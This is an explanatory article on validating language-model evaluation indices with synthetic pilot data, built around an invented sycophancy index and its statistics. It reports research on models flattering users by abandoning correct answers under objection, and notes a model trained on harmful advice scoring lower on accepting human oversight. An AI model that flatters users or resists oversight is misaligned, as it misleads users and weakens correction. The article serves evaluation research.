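# Using synthetic pilot data to validate evaluation indices for language models before real testing

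## What is a synthetic pilot, and why run one before testing real models?

Researchers want to measure traits of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These traits include how often a model states falsehoods and how readily it flatters the user. An evaluation index is a number computed from a model's outputs to measure such a trait, often by combining several components. A synthetic pilot tests an index on artificial data before researchers use it on real models. They decide in advance how much of the trait each piece of data contains, compute the index, and check whether the score tracks that amount.

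Some indices are simple, like the one in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an automated testing tool from the AI company Anthropic. A language model rates each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly some unwanted behaviour appears in it, and the index is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Others have many parts, such as the Contextual Robustness Index from the US standards agency NIST (2025), which combines labels from expert annotators with questionnaire answers from people who tried the system into a risk score out of 10.

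An index can measure something other than the trait it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which it measures that trait. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered evidence of construct validity. Most of the articles defined the trait they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

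### A flattery index as an example

Flattery is a convenient example because researchers have already studied it, under the name sycophancy, and because it looks easy to measure. We can invent an index, F, to measure it. A researcher asks a model factual questions and keeps the ones it answers correctly. In one version of the conversation, the user then objects without giving a reason, and in the other, the user neutrally asks the model to check its answer. F is the share of correct answers that the model abandons after the objection, minus the share it abandons after the neutral request.

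F uses only correct answers because a plain flip rate, the share of answers that change under pressure, counts corrections and capitulations alike, as Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. In a rerun of SycEval, a published sycophancy test, *FIGS* (2026) found that 9 of the 40 changes flagged by the grader were valid corrections. The objection in F comes without a reason because a model that yields to a good argument isn't being sycophantic.

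The subtraction removes changes that have nothing to do with the objection. Models sometimes change an answer just because they are asked again. In one part of Huang and Zhang's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about 26% of the time with no objection in the conversation. Older figures lack this correction. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Laban and colleagues, in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Without a control conversation, it's hard to say how much of that 46% was deference to the user. Huang and Zhang's own measure is similar to F, but their control deletes the objection, while F's replaces it with a neutral request.

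### Why a new index is hard to check

If F comes out high for a real model, the model may flatter a lot, or F may be faulty. To tell which, a researcher would need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how much the model flatters, which usually nobody has. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues name this lack of ground truth as a key difficulty in interpreting Bloom's scores.

Human judges are the usual substitute, and they are expensive. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) adds that human-labelled datasets exist mostly for English and need renewal as systems change. For a first trial of its index, NIST had seven annotators produce 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Even so, the annotators chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 answers about whether an application had broken its rules.

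Running the models costs money too. Huang and Zhang compared eleven models using about 760,000 replayed conversations, all of them requests to commercial services. It is better to find a mistake in the formula, such as a wrong sign, before a run of that size.

In a synthetic pilot, the designer supplies the missing truth by setting how much of the trait goes into each piece of data. This amount is the planted level. A generator then produces the data; it may be a formula, a script, an editing procedure, or a language model following instructions. Statisticians often use simulated data in this way. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, counted 264 research articles in one volume of a medical statistics journal and found at least one simulation study in 199 of them. The uses they list include checking that code is correct and that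 a new method works in the situations it was designed for.

Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, call the designer's control over the data "something of a mixed blessing", because choices about how to generate the data can strongly influence the result. At worst, the pilot is circular, meaning that an invalid index would pass it too.

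### The directional claim, and what it leaves out

The claim that a synthetic pilot usually tests is directional: more of the trait gives a higher score. Rank correlation puts a number on this. Take five texts with planted levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and suppose that an index gives them scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.90. From lowest to highest, the scores have ranks 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, while the planted levels have ranks 1 to 5 in order. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two sets of ranks. When no values tie, its formula is

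ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts. Here two texts are out of place by one rank each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Perfect agreement gives 1 and perfect reversal gives −1. A value near 0 means that the two orderings have little to do with each other.

A rank correlation ignores the distances between scores. An index that returned 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for planted levels of 10%, 50% and 90% would have a perfect correlation of 1. So a directional success doesn't show whether a score of 0.4 means twice as much flattery as 0.2, or whether the gap between two models is big enough to matter.

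Reliability, a separate matter, is whether the same thing gets the same score when measured again. When Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues had models rate the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. An index that relies on an inconsistent rater could still rise with the trait on average but be useless for telling two similar models apart.

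Averages also vary by chance, because every pilot has a limited amount of data. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of values that are reasonably compatible with the data, if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers compute such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them on average will contain the true value. This does not mean that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

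*Entropy in Conversational AI* (Cochinescu, 2026), for example, simulated pairs of agents that start out identical and measured how far they drift apart. Pairs with different histories drifted 1.87 times as far as pairs with the same history, which cleared the pass mark of 1.5. But the confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 5.07. As Cochinescu acknowledges, the data from only ten pairs could not rule out a ratio of 1, which would mean that history makes no difference.

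Evaluations of language models often omit estimates of uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) noted that question-and-answer tests rarely came with error bars, and only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. There is little excuse for this omission in a synthetic pilot, because the designer can often narrow the error bars easily by generating more data. However, more data only reduces uncertainty about how the index behaves on that generator's output, and doesn't make the simulated conversations more realistic.

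A directional result helps least with construct validity. An index can track the planted level and still respond to something else in real conversations. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues found an example in SycEval, which compares objections made before the model's answer with objections made after it. At the two weakest strengths of objection, only the early version named a specific alternative answer. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the test, so the comparison partly measured the effect of wording rather than timing.

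Flattery is also probably not a single trait. Huang and Zhang ranked ten models by how far different user messages moved them. Three civil objections that did not state the opposite view produced similar rankings, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88. Those rankings had a mean correlation of −0.01 with the rankings from messages that did state the opposite view. *PARROT* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an earlier test, Syco-bench, whose four parts correlate at less than 0.3. F uses only bare objections, so even a flawless F would measure only a small part of what people call flattery.

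### Four kinds of generator

In work on evaluation indices, "synthetic" covers any artificial data, but some fields use the word more narrowly. Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, would reserve it for data from a model fitted to individual real records. They count text from generative AI as synthetic, but would call the output of a simple numerical simulation "random" or "simulated" data.

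Synthetic pilot data can come from a numerical simulation or a scripted stand-in. A numerical simulation need not produce any text. For F, a program could decide at random whether each correct answer survives the objection, using a probability the designer picks. A scripted stand-in produces outputs in place of the language model, so that researchers can run the whole measuring pipeline. Cochinescu wrote one to expose two familiar faults, repetition when the randomness setting is low and incoherence when it is high. Everything about such data is artificial, including the link between the trait and the output. Cochinescu says the results validate the code and the metrics but are not evidence about a real language model.

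One way to make synthetic pilot data is to damage real text on purpose. *Modeling Topical Coherence in Discourse without Supervision* (2018) took student essays and replaced part of the text with sentences from essays on other topics. With 20% replaced, the coherence label dropped from 1.0 to 0.8. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) wrote templates that target particular qualities of a text and tried them on 25 metrics. Eigler and colleagues use a language model to do the damage, at six levels that run from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. The flaws are artificial, and so is the scale. The 0.8 label, for example, was calculated from the share of text replaced, not based on readers' opinions.

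A synthetic pilot can also use text or people simulated by a language model. The model may write the material from scratch, such as a flattering reply and a stubborn one to the same user. Some researchers have models answer surveys in the role of people with a given demographic profile. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) proposes a way to validate such respondents, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) collects the checks that earlier studies used, such as comparing the distributions of simulated and human answers. Both the speaker and the wording are artificial. The planted level of a trait, such as flattery, is also less certain than it looks, because it is only an instruction, and a model told to flatter mildly may flatter too much. Simulated people also have their own answering habits. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) lists 13 models, all of which showed a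 stronger tendency to agree than human respondents and chose extreme answers less often.

A **model organism**, a term borrowed from biology, is a language model deliberately prompted or trained to show a trait so that it can serve as a known positive case. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues made ten for Bloom by giving a model written instructions to behave oddly. They hid the instructions from the judge and compared each organism with the same model without instructions. For F, the organism might be a model told to give way whenever the user objects. The outputs come from a real language model in a live conversation, but the cause of the trait is artificial. The planted level in Bloom was also coarse, since a model either had the instructions or didn't.

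### What a synthetic pilot is not

"Pilot" often means a small first run on real systems. NIST's pilot was of this kind, with real applications and human testers. Cochinescu ran both kinds, starting with a scripted stand-in and then running six scripted sequences per condition on a small open model. A run on a real model shows whether the pipeline can handle real outputs, but unlike in a synthetic pilot, the true amount of the trait is unknown.

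Synthetic benchmarks are artificial tests for real models. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), a language model writes questions and answers from a set of documents, and the questions are then used to test other models. The designer has an answer key but doesn't know the true ability of the models being tested. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 47.5% generate synthetic examples to increase their size. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) also has a "pilot subset" of 25 generated reviews, but these were used to check the generating procedure before full-scale production, not to test an index. One check was whether reviews came out at the requested length, and 80% did.

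Finally, synthetic training data is meant for models to learn from, so its quality matters. *CaTS-Bench* (2025) uses machine-written captions for series of numbers. It checked about 2,900 of them, found over 98.6% factually correct, and tested whether 35 people could tell them from captions that humans had rewritten. By contrast, the designer of a synthetic pilot for an index of factual accuracy would want many false captions, as long as they knew how false each one was.

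## How is a synthetic pilot built and scored?

Morris and colleagues ask anyone planning a simulation study to specify its aims, data-generating mechanism, quantity of interest, methods under test and performance measures. *Tidy simulation* (2025) repeats this checklist, known as ADEMP, almost unchanged. A synthetic pilot for an evaluation index follows much the same order. The designer writes a prediction, chooses a generator, sets the planted levels, generates the data, computes the index blind and applies a pass rule. The flattery index F is simple enough that all of these steps can be worked through on paper.

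### Writing the prediction

The prediction "F rises with flattery" is too vague to test. It needs to specify the levels of flattery, the kind of objection and the expected pattern of scores. For example, the prediction might be that F rises at each step across simulated models that yield to a bare objection with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

The prediction should include the wording of the objection because wording can reverse a result. When Gupta and colleagues rewrote SycEval's objections so that the early and late versions both named an answer, the benchmark's finding about timing reversed in three of the five model conditions they tested. The answer format also affects results. Huang and Zhang let models reply freely, answer yes or no, or pick a lettered option. For objections that stated no opposing view, the kind F uses, the rankings of models under different formats correlated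 at only 0.30 to 0.63. Pressure also tended to push models towards "no" in the yes/no format, whichever way round the question was phrased. A prediction about F in free replies therefore doesn't apply to a yes/no version of the test.

The designer should write all this down before any data exist. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) showed why in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*. They invented a regression method that should have had no advantage over the standard method it modified, and the two performed almost identically in a simulation planned in advance. Then they altered the data generator until the new method beat another competitor in some conditions, dropped the standard method from the comparison and reported a favourable selection of the results. These changes made the new method look like an improvement. Each is easy to justify afterwards, and rerunning a simulation takes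 little effort.

Cochinescu guarded against this by recording a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the predictions file. The script stopped if the file no longer matched the hash. One tolerance did change during validation, from ±0.15 to ±0.20. Cochinescu disclosed the change, and the result (0.662 against a prediction of 0.558) fell within both tolerances.

### Choosing the generator and the planted levels

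F is computed only from a record of which correct answers survived, so a numerical simulation is enough. An index computed from text requires synthetic text. Eigler and colleagues had a language model damage texts, kept the damage level as a label, scored the results with each metric, and correlated the scores with the labels. They reversed the sign of the labels first, because the labels measure damage and the metrics measure quality, so a good metric would otherwise get a strongly negative correlation. They also tried five wordings of the damage instructions, since a result that depends on one wording is weak evidence.

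A bad index is less likely to pass by luck when there are more levels. An index unrelated to the trait will put two levels in the right order half the time and three levels one time in six. With five levels there are 120 possible orders, so the chance is below 1%. But with generated text, more levels are harder to tell apart. Eigler and colleagues stopped at six because the prompt has to describe every level, and the descriptions start to overlap.

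Only the planted trait should change from one level to the next. Otherwise, a higher score might reflect more training or different questions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained versions of the same model on 6,000 medical questions with answers, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, and each larger share included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones.

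One of the levels should be zero. Kaplan also compared two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Across 40 model versions, the 95% confidence interval for one group of questions wrongly excluded zero twice, as expected by chance. The equivalent test for F is to run the model twice with s = 0 and measure the difference between the two scores.

### Generating the data and scoring it blind

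Each simulated model gets 200 correct answers under the objection and 200 under the neutral request. With five models, that makes 2,000 random draws, each deciding whether an answer survives. Only correct answers are simulated because F discards the rest. A real model that gets 80% of the questions right would need 250 questions to produce 200 correct answers.

The way random numbers are generated can also spoil the test. A computer produces them from a starting value called a seed, which Morris and colleagues advise setting once, at the beginning. If the designer instead resets the seed to the same value before each simulated model, every model gets the same draws, and any answer that falls at s = 0.1 also falls at s = 0.2. F then can't decrease from one level to the next, so the check on the order of the levels passes automatically.

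The scoring program should receive the outcomes in shuffled order, without the planted levels. If people or a language model do the scoring, they shouldn't see the levels either. Morris and colleagues list a common pitfall: failing to separate the information available to the simulator from the information available to the estimator. In this pilot, the mistake would be to subtract the true chance rate of 0.05, which the designer knows, instead of the rate observed after the neutral request. F would then look more precise than it can be on a real model, where nobody knows the true rate.

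### Working F through

After an objection, a simulated model can abandon a correct answer in two ways. It yields, with probability s, or it doesn't yield but drops the answer by chance, with probability 0.05. The total is

P(abandon after objection) = s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.95s.

After the neutral request only chance is at work, so the probability is 0.05. Subtracting gives the expected score:

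F = 0.95s.

The slope is slightly below 1 because the objection overturns some answers that would have been abandoned anyway. At s = 0.1, the designer expects 29 of 200 answers to be abandoned after the objection and 10 of 200 after the neutral request, so F = 0.145 − 0.05 = 0.095.

An actual run will miss these values by a little. The standard error describes the typical size of the miss. For the difference between two independent shares p₁ and p₀, each based on n answers, it is

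SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n].

At s = 0.1 and n = 200 this comes to √(0.000620 + 0.000238), or about 0.029.

| s | Expected share abandoned after objection | Expected F | SE, 200 answers | SE, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.190 | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.285 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| 0.4 | 0.430 | 0.380 | 0.038 | 0.076 |

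The general formula, F = (1 − c)s, also shows a weakness in F, which depends on the chance rate c as well as on s. A model that yields 40% of the time scores 0.38 when c is 0.05, but would score only 0.30 when c is 0.26, about the rate that Huang and Zhang found for Claude Haiku 4.5 in one part of their experiment. Two equally deferential models would therefore get different scores if one abandoned its answers by chance more often. Dividing F by 1 minus the abandonment rate after the neutral request would correct this, at least under the simulation's simple assumptions.

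A pilot that keeps c at 0.05 throughout would not reveal the problem, or even show that F is better than the measure it is meant to replace. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) defines its sycophancy rate as the share of trials in which the model changes its answer, with nothing subtracted. In this simulation, that plain rate rises from 0.05 to 0.43 and ranks the models correctly, as F does. Once c varies, the plain rate can rank them wrongly. A model that never defers but has c = 0.26 gets a plain rate of 0.26, above the 0.24 of a model that defers a fifth of the time and has c = 0.05. F is 0 for the first and 0.19 for the second. Morris and colleagues recommend varying such factors in combination, since changing one at a time from a base case can hide interactions between them. Five values of s and three of c would make 15 simulated models, which still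 takes very little computing.

The simulation also assumes that a model is equally likely to yield on every question, which isn't true of real models. Huang and Zhang found that, on moral questions, a mild challenge moved models about 36 percentage points more where their repeated answers were split than where those answers always agreed. A more realistic generator would give each question its own s.

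### How many answers are enough?

The expected scores at the neighbouring levels s = 0.1 and s = 0.2 differ by 0.095. The standard error of that difference is √(0.029² + 0.034²), or about 0.045, so the gap is about 2.1 standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the two scores come out in the right order about 98% of the time.

With 50 answers per condition, every standard error doubles and the chance drops to about 86%. The chance is lower for pairs further up the scale, because shares nearer to one half are noisier. For s = 0.3 and s = 0.4, it is 96% with 200 answers and 81% with 50. All four neighbouring pairs come out right in about 91% of runs with 200 answers but in slightly under half of runs with 50, so even a sound F would fail the smaller pilot more often than it passed.

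Showing that two levels differ takes stronger evidence than getting their order right. For this, Kaplan uses a common standard, the smallest change that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the pair at 0.1 and 0.2, that is about 0.125, more than the actual gap of 0.095. The designer would need roughly 350 answers per condition to meet this standard. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions, because precision improves with the square root of the sample size. Rare traits need especially large samples. Kaplan calculates that telling a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

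The 98% chance of ordering s = 0.1 and s = 0.2 correctly assumes that the 200 answers are independent. Kaplan asked each question in six paraphrases, and the similarity of the answers multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three. If the variance of F also tripled, 200 answers would give only as much information as about 67 independent ones, and the chance would fall to 89%.

Other features of real data can reduce the sample size needed. When two models answer the same questions, an analyst can compare them question by question, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a 164-question coding test on which a model gets half the questions right. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach significance, and a paired one needs about 8. Averaging repeated answers to each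 question as well lowers the gap to between 2 and 4 points. The simulated models gain nothing from pairing because their questions are all alike and every draw is independent, so the sample size from the pilot is only a rough guide to what the real test will need.

The standard error formula is also unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, generated test results with known true scores and found that intervals labelled 95% contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If no answers change, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certain. When F is calculated from 50 answers with a chance rate of 0.05, about 8% of neutral conditions will contain no abandoned answers. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 0 abandoned answers out of 50,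 the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 7%.

Because F's generator is a short program, the designer can also repeat the whole pilot, say 1,000 times, and count how often the order comes out right. The resulting proportion has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points if the true figure is 98%. Of the 100 simulation studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, 93 didn't mention this kind of uncertainty, and only four of the 87 that reported their number of repetitions justified it.

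### Pass rules and the faults they miss

A pass rule uses the scores to decide whether the index passes. Obvious possible criteria are a minimum rank correlation, the correct order for every pair of neighbouring levels, a clear separation between the lowest and highest levels, and room for the score to move at both ends of its range.

| Pass rule | Faults it can expose | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
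| Rank correlation of at least 0.9 | Wrong sign, or no relation to the trait | One swapped pair of neighbours; scores squeezed into a tiny range |
| Every neighbouring pair in order | A reversed stretch anywhere on the scale | Gaps of the wrong size; a constant error at every level |
| Lowest and highest levels clearly separated | An index that barely responds | A flat or reversed stretch in the middle |
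| No floor or ceiling | Scores piled up at one end of the range | An index that responds to something else entirely |

With five levels and 200 answers, a sound F would pass the rank-correlation rule more than 99% of the time, while an index unrelated to the trait would pass about 4% of the time. If the rule instead required every pair of levels to be in order, the unrelated index would pass under 1% of the time, but a sound F would fail in about 9% of runs.

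The neighbour rule can also give too much weight to tiny differences. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, comes with a reanalysis of a public ranking of models. A third of the gaps between adjacent places were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A stricter rule would require a confidence interval above zero for each gap, and the designer would need more data to meet it.

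The extremes are easy to separate because the expected gap between s = 0 and s = 0.4 is more than eight standard errors with 200 answers and more than four with 50. An index that jumped to 0.38 at the first sign of deference and stayed there would pass this rule, although it couldn't distinguish a slightly deferential model from a very deferential one.

Detecting floor and ceiling effects requires looking at the individual scores. Kaplan had a language model rate replies from 1 to 7, and 97% of the replies from the version trained only on correct advice got a 7, which left almost no room for higher scores. Cochinescu had a similar problem with a measure of consistent style. The scripted stand-in wrote in such a distinctive style under every condition that the measure hit its ceiling and couldn't distinguish the conditions.

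A designer can also create a floor by accident. At s = 0, F should be slightly negative about as often as it is slightly positive. A designer who finds a negative flattery score absurd might replace it with zero, which would raise the average at s = 0 to about 0.009 even though the data contains no flattery.

The designer of a numerical simulation knows the right score as well as the right order, but none of these rules uses the right score. If a programmer forgets to subtract the neutral condition, every score might be 0.05 too high, while the order is still perfect and the extremes are still far apart. But the average at s = 0 over 1,000 repetitions should be within about 0.001 of zero, so an average of 0.05 would reveal the mistake. Morris and colleagues call this kind of systematic error bias, and it was the most common performance measure in their review. Checking for bias is a good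 additional pass rule wherever the generator is a formula. It's much harder to apply to text from a language model, because nobody can derive the correct score for "moderate flattery".

An index can satisfy all of these rules and still be invalid, so what a pass proves is a separate matter.

### Composite indices can hide a dead component

Suppose the designer decides that flattery includes more than giving way and adds a second component, the share of replies that praise the user. The new index is the average of F and this praise rate. But the program that detects praise is broken and reacts to a stock phrase that appears in 30% of every simulated model's replies, so the praise rate is always 0.3.

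| s | F | Praise rate | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.190 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.380 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

The composite rises from 0.15 to 0.34 in perfect order, so its expected rank correlation with the planted level is 1, the same as for F alone, even though half of the index contributes nothing to the ordering. If the 30% is an estimate from 200 replies per model, the added noise lowers the chance of ordering s = 0.1 and s = 0.2 correctly from 98% to about 93%, a drop nobody would notice in a single run.

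The composite can also rise when one of its components moves in the wrong direction. If the praise rate fell from 0.3 to 0.1 while F rose from 0 to 0.38, the composite would still increase from 0.15 to 0.24.

An average behaves like this by design. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026), a paper on measures of wellbeing, points out that an arithmetic mean lets a surplus in one dimension fully make up for a deficit in another. Changing the formula doesn't fix the flattery index. The geometric mean of its two components also rises at every step, from 0 to 0.34, and so does the smaller component, from 0 to 0.3.

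A component's official weight also doesn't show its actual influence, which can differ because of the properties of the data, as *Purely analytic composites* (2026) discusses. Here the designer gave each component a weight of one half, but all of the expected change between levels comes from F.

Conversely, an average can hide components that did respond. In a preliminary run, Kaplan compared an unmodified model with one trained entirely on harmful advice, using questions about seven traits. The overall score showed no clear change, moving by −2.6 percentage points with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. But the score for declining self-interested options dropped by about 18 points, and the score for accepting human oversight dropped by about 16, though the second drop was borderline.

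Each component therefore needs a separate check, with its own prediction, planted levels and pass rule. Ideally, the designer varies one trait while holding the others constant. For the flattery index, that means simulated replies that differ only in the amount of praise. The broken detector would return 0.3 for all of them. Cochinescu's controls included a deliberately bland text that scored a perfect 1.000 for consistency and 0.000 for novelty. The average of the two would have been 0.5, but the protocol required both scores to pass.

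Checking each component separately makes a pilot harder to pass, even for a good index. If five independent components each have a 91% chance of getting every level in order, all five will do so in only about 62% of runs. A designer who wants strict rules for every component has to generate more data for each.

The thresholds need checking too. In Cochinescu's first run on a real model, the calibration procedure set the pass mark for one of the two novelty measures at 0.0. That measure can't go below zero, so every result would have passed.

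## What do a pass and a failure show?

When F passes its pilot, the simulated models that yield more often get higher scores, and every level is in the right place. A researcher might then conclude that the code works, that F measures flattery, or that one chatbot flatters more than another. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard in *Severe Testing* (2025) helps separate these conclusions. Under this standard, data count as evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and would probably not have passed so well if it were false. A test that meets the second condition is severe. One pilot can test one claim severely and another hardly at all, so each conclusion needs its own check.

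### Which conclusions a pass supports

| Conclusion | What would happen in the pilot if it were false? | Does a pass support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs from start to finish | An error, or missing scores | Yes |
| The sign is right | Scores would fall as the planted level rose | Yes |
| The scale doesn't saturate | Scores would bunch up at one end | Yes, within the planted range |
| The planned sample size is enough to recover the planted differences | Levels would often come out in the wrong order | Yes, for data as noisy as the simulated data |
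| Real models differ in flattery | Nothing would change | No |
| F measures flattery in real models | Possibly nothing would change | Not by itself |
| The differences between real models are large | Nothing would change | No |

The sample-size conclusion needs repeated runs, because a single pass could easily be luck.

The designer chooses the size of the differences, so that size is unrelated to the gap between two real chatbots. Raising the probability of yielding in steps of 0.02 instead of 0.1 would have shrunk the gaps in F from 0.095 to 0.019.

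Code can also run without doing what its author thinks it does. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) edited questions from safety benchmarks and measured how much the scores of two language models changed. One type of edit changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring program built its prompts separately and never read the new labels. On two benchmarks, 100% of these edits left the scored prompt unchanged. A check on an older part of the code had put that share at 0.2% and 1.8%. Nothing crashed, and a reader could have taken the unchanged scores as a sign of robust models. In a synthetic pilot, unchanged scores are much harder to misread because the designer knows they should change.

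### The evidence as a likelihood ratio

How far a pass supports the validity of F depends on how often an invalid index would pass too. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds of validity after the result = odds before × P(result if valid) / P(result if invalid).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher gives an index a 50% chance of being valid, and valid indices pass 95% of the time while invalid ones pass 30% of the time (these rates are invented for illustration). A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, which raises the probability of validity to 76%. A failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.70, or 1/14, which lowers it to about 7%.

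| Chance that an invalid index passes | Probability of validity after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, valid and invalid indices pass equally often, so neither result changes the odds. This is the circular pilot.

The starting odds also matter. If only one new index in five is valid, a pass at the 30% rate raises the probability of validity from 20% to 44%, so the index is still more likely invalid than valid.

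Nobody knows how often invalid indices in general would pass, but a designer can work out the rate for a particular rival. If the rule is that every neighbouring pair of levels must be in order, with 200 answers per condition, F passes about 91% of the time and an index unrelated to flattery passes less than 1% of the time, so a pass favours F by more than 100 to 1. The plain flip rate, which subtracts nothing for answers that a model abandons by chance, passes about 95% of the time if the chance rate is the same for every simulated model. It passes slightly more often than F because subtracting the neutral condition adds noise, so a pass is no evidence for F over the plain flip rate.

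The result changes if the pilot includes the two models from the earlier example. One never defers but often changes its answers by chance, and the other defers a fifth of the time but rarely changes its answers by chance. With 200 answers per condition, F puts this pair in the right order more than 99% of the time, while the plain rate does so only about 32% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 3.1, close to the ratio in the invented example.

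Running the same pilot a second time adds less evidence than the first run did. Two independent passes with a likelihood ratio of 3.2 each would raise the probability of validity from 50% to 91%. But two runs of the same pilot aren't independent, because an index with a flaw that the generator can't reveal will pass both for the same reason.

### Mayo's objections to the ratio

A likelihood ratio compares only two hypotheses, and Mayo warns that the winner may still be poorly tested. In one of the paper's examples, seeing a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white wins by an infinite ratio. But one white swan does very little to rule out the possibility that 30% or 60% of swans are white. The 100-to-1 result for F has the same weakness. It rules out an index that produces random numbers, which probably nobody would have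 proposed, but it doesn't rule out the plain flip rate.

Mayo also objects that a ratio calculated from the final data ignores how the researcher got them. For example, a designer might try up to three generators and report the first pass. If an invalid index has an independent 30% chance of passing each time, it will pass at least once 66% of the time, while a valid index will almost certainly pass at least once. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, so the reported pass raises the probability of validity only from 50% to 60%.

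Mayo's opponents, the Bayesians van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, accept that their ratio stays the same however severe the test was. Pilot designers don't have to settle that dispute, because they can treat the pass itself as the data and use the pass rates of the whole search, as in the calculation above. If they tried three generators, they can't use the rates for only one.

*The Certainty Bound* (2026) also describes a severe test in terms of error rates, as one that rarely gives a false alarm and reliably detects a real effect. It calculates how strong the test must be for given starting odds. But it calls this standard only "severity-like", because Mayo's full idea also depends on which specific error the test checks for. For F, one such error is mistaking random changes of answer for deference, and a pilot with a constant chance rate doesn't check for it.

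### Why a failure is still useful

When an index fails a circular pilot, the probability that the index is valid stays at 50%, but the failure is strong evidence of a fault somewhere. The index should pass easily because it shares an assumption with the generator. The likely causes of a failure are a mistake in the scoring code or the generator, too small a sample, or a badly chosen pass rule.

The same arithmetic applies to faults in the code. Suppose one script in ten has a serious fault, working scripts pass 95% of the time, and faulty ones pass 10% of the time. A failure raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 67%, while a pass lowers it to about 1%. So a pilot can be well worth running to find faults in the code, even if it provides no evidence about validity.

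Trad and Sanchez's *Toward Realistic Modelling, Imaging and Inversion Testing* describes how seismologists develop software that reconstructs underground structures from recorded waves. Developers begin with a small artificial model whose exact structure they know, because they couldn't otherwise check that every step is correct. Trad and Sanchez treat the result as an upper limit on quality if the test data were generated with the same algorithm that the software uses to interpret them, a shortcut known as the inverse crime. An evaluation index that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work under worse ones.

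Fixing one fault can introduce another, as happened when Li and colleagues fixed the problem with the unread labels. Their new scorer retrieved only the language model's most probable next words and treated any answer missing from that list as impossible. As a result, the measured effect of some edits dropped to exactly zero. They found the bug only because they inspected the scorer's raw output after the rerun. A designer should therefore repeat the pilot after every change to the code, including bug fixes.

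A failure may be due to a fault in the generator. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tried out a statistical test for interactions, cases in which two factors together shift a language model's answer by more than the sum of their separate effects. The synthetic data were supposed to contain no interactions, but the test reported them in 8 of 45 data sets, and in 9 when it used more random draws. The generator had created them by rounding a hidden score to a whole-number answer, as on a questionnaire. Suppose the hidden score is 2.2, each factor adds 0.2, and the answer changes from 2 to 3 at 2.5. Either factor alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both give 2.6, which rounds to 3. This interaction is real even though nobody planted it, so a designer who trusted the label "no interaction" would have wrongly concluded that the test was faulty.

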